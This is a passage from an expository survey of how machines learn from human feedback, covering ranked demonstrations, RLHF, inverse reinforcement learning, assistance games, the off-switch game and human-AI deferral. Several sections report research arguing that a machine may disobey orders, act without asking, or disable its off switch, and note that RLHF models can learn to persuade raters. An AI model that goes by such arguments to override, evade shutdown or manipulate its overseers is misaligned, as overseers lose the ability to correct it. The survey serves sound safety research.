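Comparisons can also make old demonstrations more useful. Earlier methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations mostly looked for one that made the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so the learned policy tended to inherit the demonstrator's limits. T-REX (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*) starts from attempts ranked from worst to best. It uses the same formula to learn a reward that gives better-ranked attempts higher totals, then trains a policy on that reward.

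Suppose three recorded drives spend 40, 30 and 20 seconds stuck behind lorries, and the owner ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward that penalizes waiting fits the ranking, and a policy trained on it would try to avoid waiting altogether, which none of the drives did. But if the better drives were also faster, a reward for speed would fit the ranking equally well, and a policy trained on that reward might learn to break the speed limit.

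Brown and colleagues report that T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. On the robot tasks, the demonstrations came from partly trained programs and the rankings came from the true score. The robot results therefore show that extrapolating beyond the demonstrations can work when the rankings are right, but they provide less evidence about how well people rank.

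People don't have to rank anything in D-REX, a follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. It then learns a reward from the resulting ranking. The paper also proves when a learner is sure to beat its demonstrator:

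(best possible score) − (demonstrator's score) > e + 2d ÷ (1 − γ).

Here d is the largest error in the learned reward at any step, and e measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. Suppose d = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and e = 5, so the right-hand side is 25. If the best possible score is 100, the theorem guarantees that the learner beats a demonstrator who scores 70. The learner may also beat one who scores 80, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the learned reward must be for the guarantee to hold.

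Rankings help because they rule out candidate reward functions. If each comparison eliminated a random half of the remaining candidates, seven comparisons would eliminate more than 99 per cent of the original set. Real comparisons don't eliminate candidates at random like this, so D-REX generates many comparisons by adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour. But these comparisons only show how behaviour gets worse than the demonstrator's. If a driver always brakes behind stopped lorries, the noisy copies will brake less and change lanes more, and D-REX will rank them lower. The learned reward would then probably favour braking. A person ranking real drives could reverse that preference by ranking lane changes above braking.

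The ranking method is still in use. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranked part of a dataset, then uses it to label the rest, so a policy can train on recorded data alone.

### Written answers, edits and ratings

Language models learn from people in similar ways, the simplest being behavioural cloning on answers that people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared this with learning from judgements, using Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. One set of models learned to reproduce those summaries. Another set started from these clones and learned by reinforcement learning from a reward model, which was trained on about 65,000 comparisons in which paid raters chose the better of two summaries.

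A model that perfectly imitated the posters' summaries should beat them about half the time. A large model trained to imitate them won 43 per cent of comparisons, while a model one-tenth its size that had also trained on human comparisons won 61 per cent. The largest model trained on comparisons still won about 65 per cent after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. Raters gave its summaries a perfect score 45 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the posters' summaries.

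These models outdid Reddit users summarizing their own posts, which is a lower standard than professional editing. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries, so the study doesn't show which use of a rater's hour is better. And the training didn't leave imitation behind. It subtracted a penalty of

β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the cloned model)

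from each summary's reward. A summary that the new model wrote 20 times as readily as the clone would lose about 3β. With a weak penalty, the summaries eventually got worse.

An edit falls between a written answer and a rating. Correcting a model's draft resembles a takeover, because the person starts from where the system left off. A developer can train the model to copy the edited text, which ties it to the editor's writing ability. Or the developer can treat the edit as a comparison in which the new version is preferred, so the model learns what made it better and can improve further in the same way. A draft the user left unedited is weaker evidence of their preference, since they may have been in a hurry.

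Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with the smallest possible changes, then tested whether reward models preferred the edited versions. The largest reward model they tested did so 83 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84 per cent of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 63 and 76 per cent, so the reward model had a much stronger bias towards length than the people did. A model trained on that reward would learn to be wordier than people wanted.

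For a robot, a hint such as "more to the left" is similar to a small edit. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) trains a network to predict such hints and uses it to steer a robot's exploration, while a task reward determines what the robot finally learns. In simulated billiards, good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels as hints to give the same speed-up, and in a navigation task for a four-legged robot they needed almost ten times as many. A computer program gave the feedback in these tests. In a later test on a real robot with human feedback, collecting 500 hints took 40 minutes.

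The different kinds of feedback limit a model in different ways:

| Feedback | How a model can use it | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Clone it | The writer's skill |
| Edit | Clone it | The editor's skill |
| Edit | Rank the new version above the old | The editor's judgement |
| Comparison or rating | Train a reward model, then search | The rater's judgement |
| Checkable result, such as a passed software test | Use it directly as the reward | What the test covers |

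In 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models typically use written answers to teach a model its basic manner, comparisons to teach qualities such as tone and helpfulness, and checkable results for much of the training in mathematics and programming. Learning from comparisons, usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* or RLHF, remains one of the main tools for making models behave as their developers intend. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they rely on the same assumptions about how people choose.

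### Approval or imitation?

Approval also interests AI safety researchers because a judge can penalize serious errors and ignore harmless differences. Cloning applies the same rule to every departure from the person's behaviour. For example, Stiennon and colleagues point out that the usual training score for text doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym.

Imitation can also be dangerous when the machine can't do everything the person can. Suppose an operator with quick reflexes slips into narrow gaps in traffic, and the car's brakes respond half a second later than the operator expects. A clone copies the operator into the gap and can't finish the manoeuvre safely. Someone judging the car's own driving would tell it to wait. Stiennon and colleagues similarly suggest that imitating human driving may be much less safe than driving to satisfy human preferences.

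A system that does whatever a person would approve of after thinking it over is sometimes called *approval-directed*. TAMER is a simple example. It picks the action with the highest predicted immediate approval, so it has no incentive to arrange for more praise later. Systems that collect praise as a reward can learn to repeat a loop of actions that earns it, as MacGlashan and colleagues warn. Choosing actions by immediate approval avoids this problem only when the system judges each action separately. In RLHF for text, the reward covers a whole answer, and a model can learn to persuade its raters.

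Imitation has a safety advantage because a good copy stays close to what people already do. A system that searches for high approval has no such limit, and it may find behaviour that looks good to the judge for bad reasons. The penalty in the summarization study is a compromise that lets the model improve on its human examples while keeping it fairly close to them.

A system trained on approval can do better than its judge for the same reason that a copy can beat an operator by always taking the operator's most common action. If a rater chooses the better of two clips only 70 per cent of the time, the reward gap between them settles at ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about +0.85, so a policy that fully optimizes the reward always produces the better behaviour. But if most raters are fooled in some kind of situation and choose the better clip only 40 per cent of the time, the gap is about −0.41, and the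 policy always produces the worse behaviour there.

The question becomes pressing when a model knows more than the people judging it. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor and ends up better than the supervisor's own labels. The arithmetic above suggests that this should work where the supervisor's errors are scattered and fail where they follow a pattern the model can learn, but it gives no way to tell from the labels alone which kind of error they contain. Stiennon and colleagues expect mistakes to become subtler as systems improve, and many raters would miss the same subtle mistakes. Some researchers want to give judges tools to help them follow the model's work.

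Tetris is an old example of the limit. Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER programs, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The other methods they list had cleared five lines or fewer by then. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program any better, but much better play was possible. Two programs that trained on the game's own score went on to clear more than 300,000 lines per game, though they needed thousands of games. The programs also differed in other ways, so the type of feedback doesn't explain the whole gap.

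### What the rater believes about the machine

Approval also goes wrong in the example of the narrow gap in traffic if the rater misjudges what the car can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of two routes, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one inland. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes slips. A rater who watches a clip of the cliff route has to guess how well the car will drive after training.

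In a simplified version, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one leads to a situation where the machine wins or loses 10. If the rater expects the machine to win nine times out of ten, the risky action looks worth +8. If the trained machine will actually win only four times out of ten, the risky action is worth −2, and the rater's preference trains the machine to choose the worse action.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect what people prefer. Participants compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash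 preferred the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small, and the third group didn't differ clearly from either.

The study didn't train a car on those answers. The evidence that beliefs change the learned policy comes from a proof and from a simulation in which a program played the rater. The machine crossed a small grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves were random. The simulated rater assumed a share that might be wrong. The average scores after training were:

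| Random moves the rater assumed | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct belief gave the best score in three of the four columns. Raters who expected too much taught an unreliable machine to walk close to the cliff. The first column matters more for a machine that could outperform its operator. The machine never slipped there, but it lost more than half its score when the rater assumed that it did. A safety driver who expects the car to make as many mistakes as a person may teach it to be more cautious than it needs to be.

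Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. Showing current behaviour would also help with COACH-style feedback, since people can judge improvement only if they know how the learner currently behaves. But current behaviour is an imperfect guide, because the ideal rater in Dandekar and colleagues' theory would judge by what the system will be able to do after training, which they acknowledge is hard to predict.

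## Can a system work out what the operator meant, and should it then disobey?

The reward models in the last section learned from people's judgements of behaviour, but a system can also learn a reward from what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. The car can then treat a correction as evidence about the driver's goal and pursue that goal in its own way, sometimes by doing something the driver never did or even by refusing an order.

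### From a swerve to a goal

A car comes up behind the stopped lorry and plans to brake gently. At 60 metres, the driver takes over and swerves into the left lane. Suppose the system allows for two goals, a fast trip and a comfortable one, with these invented values:

| Action | Value if the driver wants speed | Value if the driver wants comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 0 | 2 |
| Swerve left at 60 metres | 2 | 0 |
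| Change lanes gradually from 200 metres | 1.9 | 1 |

Before the takeover, the system assigns comfort a probability of 80 per cent. The car brakes because, at that probability, braking is worth 1.6 on average and the gradual lane change is worth 1.18.

To learn from the swerve, the system needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual one is the exponential formula from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where a higher β means a more reliable person. At 60 metres, only braking and swerving are still possible. With β = 1, a driver who wants speed swerves with a probability of e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 88 per cent. A driver who wants comfort swerves with a probability of 12 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies these by the starting probabilities:

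speed: 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176

comfort: 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096

The probability that the driver wants speed is now 0.176 ÷ 0.272, or 65 per cent. Braking is worth 0.70 on average, swerving 1.30 and the gradual lane change 1.59, so next time the car will change lanes from 200 metres, although the driver has never done so. HG-DAgger would instead have added the swerve to its examples.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the driver is assumed to be. With β = 0.2, the two kinds of driver swerve with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, so a swerve raises the probability that the driver wants speed only to 27 per cent, and the car keeps braking.

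### A push on the arm

A robot arm can apply the same idea while it works. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) consider an arm that carries a mug of coffee to a table and holds it too high, so someone pushes the arm down. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the arm has the wrong objective, whereas most controllers treat it as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its old path.

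Their objective is a weighted sum of features, such as how upright the mug is and how close it stays to the table. The computer bends the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path that the person wanted. Each weight then changes by

α × (feature's total on the person's path − feature's total on the robot's path),

where α sets the speed of learning. If closeness to the table totals 4 on the robot's path and 6 on the person's, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. Because the weight has changed and not just the path, the arm will also move closer to a second table that nobody has corrected it on.

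A push can also tilt the mug by accident, and this rule would then lower the weight on keeping it upright. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the feature the person most probably meant to change. In their user studies, a seven-jointed arm started with the wrong objective. Participants taught it the task by pushing it, and preferred it to an arm that did not learn.

### Sharing a goal that only one side knows

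Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the machine watches a person going about their business. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this approach has two flaws. First, a robot that watches people make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, not to seek coffee for itself. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is.

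Their alternative is now called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a belief about it. Both gain when the machine learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach it and the machine has a reason to learn.

In one of their examples, θ is a person's preference for paperclips over staples, between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person who ignores the robot makes two staples, which are worth 1.02. A robot that reads this as expert behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its best estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of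 each, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach. A safety driver who knows the car is learning might exaggerate a correction, and a system that took the exaggeration literally would learn the wrong goal.

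Assistance games are hard to solve computationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the goal, and its method also works when the person makes mistakes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments mostly had ten or fewer. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the full planning problem as too slow for a robot to solve while running, and uses a simpler strategy instead.

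### What obedience costs

A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses these two cases to introduce a simplified assistance game. In each round, a person orders an action, and the machine either carries it out or chooses another.

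A machine that always obeys performs exactly as well as its orders. Suppose the driver behind the lorry wants speed but orders the right action, swerving, only 88 per cent of the time. An obedient car then gets 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average. A car that has inferred the goal from many such orders swerves every time and gets 2. Always taking the driver's most common action would do as well in this situation, but an inferred goal also applies to situations where the driver has given no orders.

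Milli and colleagues prove that when the rounds are independent and the machine's model of the person is right, a machine that acts on its average estimate of the goal does at least as well, in expectation, as one that obeys. The two do equally well in every round only if the person never errs. The machine has to disobey some of the time to gain anything over obedience. It eventually gains most from people who make many mistakes, though it learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier evidence.

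The danger is a wrong model, especially one that leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose people are working beside the stopped lorry, and the driver orders the car to halt 150 metres back. If the system considers only speed and comfort, and another action is better on both, no weighting of the two makes the order the best choice, so the car will never obey it, however often the driver repeats it. In simulations with randomly generated choices, machines that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

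A wrong estimate of the person's reliability can be less serious. The car in the swerve example combined the evidence with a starting belief, so its choice depended on β. If a machine instead picks the goal that best explains the orders, it makes the same choices for any positive β, because changing β rescales the estimated goal without changing which action is best. That machine is also at least as likely to follow the person's first order as any other machine that infers goals from orders.

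Milli and colleagues use this tendency to detect missing features. The machine obeys every order for an initial period, which was ten rounds in their test. For each order, it estimates the goal from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action. If its list of features is adequate, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the list is probably missing something, and the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were. But the simulated people followed the exponential formula exactly, which real people don't. The researchers recommend that machines err on the side of obedience for now. The theorem can't establish that a particular system's choice is better than its operator's.

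### The off switch

The same reasoning applies to an order to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a machine that is considering an action worth U to a person. Only the person knows U. The machine can act at once and bypass the off switch, shut itself down, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

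A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting for their decision keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine's estimate allows both positive and negative values of U. A machine that treats its reward as certain has no such reason to wait, since it learns nothing from the person's decision.

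*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant program can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The program's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the program asks, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose the program is more confident that Alice would want the hotel, with an estimate spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the program gains little by asking.

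Even small errors by Alice can remove it. The last two rows below assume that she answers wrongly at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake.

| | Estimate from −40 to 60 | Estimate from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Ask, and Alice never errs | 18 | 40.5 |
| Ask, and Alice errs one time in ten | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| Error rate above which asking stops paying | 31% | 1.2% |

The effect is the same if Alice answers correctly and the program mishears her, a possibility that Neth raises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, as in the exponential formula, and that the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

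σ² × (how steeply the person's approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess).

The first part is the value of the information in the person's decision, which shrinks as the machine becomes more certain or the person less reliable. The second part is what the machine would lose if the off switch were triggered at random. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. A machine that is completely certain of U would wait for the person's decision only if that person never errs.

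In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and too much uncertainty made it ineffective, so designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. The argument also doesn't apply to every system that learns from interruptions, because training that penalizes every takeover, as RLIF's does, rewards the system for avoiding takeovers.

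### Where the off-switch argument breaks down

The machine's reason to wait depends on the rest of its program being right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one machine out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine calculates 2 or 54 instead. It then rates the risky action higher in both cases, and no order from the person can change its choice, including an order to shut down. Five per cent of runs lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, and the other runs are worth at most 2 each, too little to make up for the loss.

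If engineers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then stop any machine that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average, but the approach fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situation where the button works. Carey still argues for systems whose shutdown depends on one small, verified component rather than on a flawless model of everything people value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, giving the machine a separate reward for keeping the switch working. It also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a machine can obey every shutdown order and still do harm.

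A machine may also have good reason not to wait when it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that is about to run code to delete some files. The code may suit the old or the new version of the operating system, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
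|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

The person knows only which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows only which kind of code it has. If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the person's goal does better by sometimes acting without asking her, even though she makes no mistakes. If it could tell her everything it had observed, it could leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, sometimes makes the best assistant ask less often.

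Other sources of information also weaken the argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another way to learn U might disable its switch, learn U, and only then decide what to do. Neth adds that learning isn't always worthwhile, even when it uses no resources. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

### Goal or mistake?

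Disobedience is justified only if the system can tell a person's goals from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward, some planner would produce those actions from it.

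A driver who always brakes gently behind stopped lorries may want comfort and be good at achieving it. The driver may instead want discomfort and always do the opposite of what would achieve it, or want nothing and brake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same driving in every situation, so more observation can't separate them. But a car acting on the second explanation would give the driver the roughest ride it could.

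A preference for simple explanations would favour wrong accounts of what the driver wants. The account in which the driver wants the opposite and does the opposite needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The account based on habit is probably simpler than the truth, because an accurate description of a person has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and had a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The results about the false accounts come with proofs, but the argument that the true account is complex is informal.

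They conclude that any system that infers goals needs *normative assumptions*, or assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The exponential formula is one such assumption, and it fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a driver wants to brake early but always brakes late, and early braking is worth 2 more than late braking. With β = 1, the formula gives a late brake a probability of 12 per cent, and ten in a row less than one in a billion. The system would conclude that the driver likes braking late, and further evidence would only make it more confident.

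Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that a machine could also use. Most later work examines how wrong those assumptions can be before the inferred goal becomes useless.

For random mistakes, the answer is fairly reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the exponential formula identifies the best actions even with the wrong β, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The late braker doesn't meet that condition. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the effect of misjudging how random a person is. The bound grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the bound. In small simulated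 grids, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that slightly underestimating people's reliability was better than overestimating it.

An observer that assumes less about people can infer less about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still improving at a task. If the observer assumes only that they do nearly as well as possible in the long run, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the others. A car whose left lane is blocked would need that ranking to choose another action. If the observer also assumes the exponential formula, it can estimate the whole reward, but errors in the formula carry over to the estimate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the standard models of people are wrong in most applications,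 though it also cites experiments in which the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the person improved.

Another reply is for the system to intervene as well as observe. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) looks at confirmation bias, which makes people learn more from good news than from bad. A biased person can behave exactly like an unbiased person whose rewards have been rescaled, so the system deliberately changes the person's rewards and observes the response. This can expose a bias whose form the researchers already know, but the general problem remains because they still have to decide which biases to look for.

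*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares this work with research in economics, notes that if the reward is known, a record of choices can help to identify people's beliefs instead. Its example is a player who is serving and earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. An operator who steers a robot arm to plug in a memory card is in much the same position, since the goal is clear and a slow or crooked attempt is plainly a mistake. When a driver brakes behind a lorry, it is much harder to know whether braking was the goal or a mistake.

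## When should the system's choice replace the operator's?

A driver who is about to hit a stopped lorry almost certainly doesn't want to, so a system can brake to correct the mistake even if it knows little about the driver's other goals. Designers can therefore avoid much of the difficulty of telling people's goals from their mistakes by letting a system overrule them only in situations specified beforehand. Designers still have to decide which situations qualify and how much evidence it takes to add one.

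### A list written in advance

With *automatic emergency braking*, a car tracks the vehicle ahead with radar or cameras and brakes by itself if a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted. Some F-16 fighter jets have a similar safeguard against flying into the ground. A computer keeps predicting the flight path and comparing it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot doesn't recover in time, the aircraft rolls its wings level, pulls up and returns control. Pilots sometimes pass out in hard turns, when a warning can't help them.

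The case for letting these systems act alone is strong because nobody wants the outcome they prevent, sensors can measure how near it is, and there is no time to ask the operator. The action is also brief and simple, so engineers can test it thoroughly. A needless intervention can still do harm, since another car may run into one that brakes for no reason. Engineers therefore set the systems to act late.

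The late trigger limits what such a list can achieve. In the earlier traffic example, easing off at 250 metres had a cost of 1 and braking hard at the end had a cost of 10. Emergency braking would help a driver who missed the traffic, but not one who habitually brakes late. To improve on ordinary driving, the system would have to take over decisions that the driver could also make, and somebody would have to show that it makes them better than the driver does.

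### How much better, and how sure?

Suppose a warehouse assigns parcels at random either to a robot arm working alone or to an operator who steers the same kind of arm by remote control. The robot packs 360 of its 400 parcels correctly, or 90 per cent, and the operator packs 336 of 400, or 84 per cent. The robot leads by 6 points, but another 800 parcels would give a somewhat different figure. The usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is

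d ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where d is the observed difference, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of cases each side handled. Here the part after the ± comes to 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 1.4 to 10.6.

The warehouse could let the robot replace the operator if the lower end of this interval is above a *margin* chosen before the test. A margin of zero requires only evidence that the robot is better, while a margin of two points requires evidence that it is better by more than two points. The larger margin makes sense when the change has drawbacks that the test doesn't measure, such as the operator losing the skill to step in when the robot fails.

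| Parcels each | Interval for the robot's lead | Margin of zero | Margin of two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.4 to 10.6 points | Passes | Fails |
| 100 | −3.3 to 15.3 points | Fails | Fails |

At the same success rates, the robot would just pass the two-point margin with 540 parcels each. But a robot whose true lead is six points would pass a test of that size only about half the time, because the observed lead varies by chance. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 1,100 parcels each. The rule leaves the operator in charge when the evidence is weak, so a failed test doesn't show that the operator is better.

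An overall success rate can also hide a situation in which the system is worse. Suppose that each side's 400 parcels consisted of 320 boxes and 80 soft bags:

| Who packs | Boxes (320) | Soft bags (80) | All parcels (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 310 | 50 | 360 |
| Operator | 266 | 70 | 336 |
| Robot packs boxes, operator packs bags | 310 | 70 | 380 |

For boxes alone, the robot leads the operator by almost 14 points, and the lower end of the interval is about 9, well above the two-point margin. For bags, the robot is 25 points worse. Assigning parcels by type gives a success rate of 95 per cent, higher than either the robot or the operator achieves alone.

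The warehouse has to choose the categories before it sees the results. If it tested 20 categories in which the robot and the operator were equally good, the robot would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of passing the zero margin in at least one by luck.

The rule also counts every failure equally. A robot that occasionally crushes a parcel may be worse than an operator who more often puts one in the wrong bin, so the warehouse may need to compare average costs rather than failure rates. Rare accidents are even harder to account for, because a test of 400 parcels will almost certainly miss one that happens once in 10,000 parcels.

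### Deciding case by case

The division into boxes and bags is a simple version of *learned deferral*, in which a model decides who should handle each case. It estimates the probability that the system will get the case right, p_S, and the probability that the person will, p_H. If the person's time has a cost c, the model hands over the case when

p_H − c > p_S.

Suppose c is 0.05. For a soft bag, p_H is 0.88 and p_S is 0.63, so the operator packs it. For a dented box, p_H is 0.88 and p_S is 0.85, so the robot packs it, because the operator's advantage of 0.03 is too small to justify the interruption. A simpler system that handed over to the operator whenever its confidence fell below some level would send the operator cases that the operator is just as likely to get wrong.

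The model learns these probabilities from cases where the right answer is known and people's decisions are on record. It works best when such records are plentiful and the work doesn't change. But p_H describes the people in the records, so it may not fit a new or tired operator. Neither estimate is reliable for a kind of parcel that nobody has packed before. Deferral also takes time. A car can't defer to its driver half a second before a collision, so a fixed list suits emergency braking better.

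Deferral gives each decision to either the person or the system, but a system can sometimes do better by using the person's choice as information. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) simulates a physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician sees the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. Privacy rules limit the automated agent to the hormone level, although it knows exactly how treatment affects patients in general. The physician did worse than random guessing, and the agent alone did no better than guessing. An agent that also received the physician's intended decision and could override it did better than both.

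A simpler invented case shows how bad advice can help. Suppose a drug helps the half of patients who are in low spirits and harms the rest, and a doctor who can see their mood makes the right choice 30 per cent of the time. An agent that can't see mood is right 50 per cent of the time, but if it hears the doctor's intended choice and does the opposite, it is right 70 per cent of the time. The doctor's choice depends on the patient's mood, so it gives the agent information it can't get any other way.

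Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that takes the person's intended action into account never does worse than the best policy that ignores it. The two policies do equally well if the person's decision depends only on things the agent also observes. So a test that compares the agent's accuracy with the person's, like the one in the warehouse, can't show that the person is dispensable. Zhang and Bareinboim also study the case where advice is limited and the agent has to decide when to ask for it.

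These proofs concern the best possible policies and assume that people's habits stay the same. To learn how to use the doctor's choices, a hospital would have to record what the doctor intended and then sometimes do something else. A doctor who found out that the hospital was reversing the advice would probably start giving different advice.

In practice, the system usually advises and the person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on such arrangements in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

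This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to someone who combines the two sources of information perfectly. People who must judge a system's advice often accept its mistakes or reject its good suggestions. Giving the operator a veto can therefore lower the success rate in situations where the system has passed the margin. A veto can still be the right choice if the operator catches rare, serious failures that the test was too small to show.

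### Gates that call for help

In robotics, engineers often let the robot act by default and build a *gate* that calls a person when something looks wrong. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two warning signs. The first is *novelty*, which is measured by training several copies of the policy on different random samples of the person's data and checking how much their proposed actions differ. The copies mostly agree in familiar situations but differ more in situations far from the data.

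The second sign is *risk*, which is 1 minus a critic's estimate of the probability that the robot will finish the task from its current position. The estimate gives slightly less weight to slower success. Risk is needed because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For example, a robot threading a ring over a peg may have seen the tight spot many times and still get stuck there.

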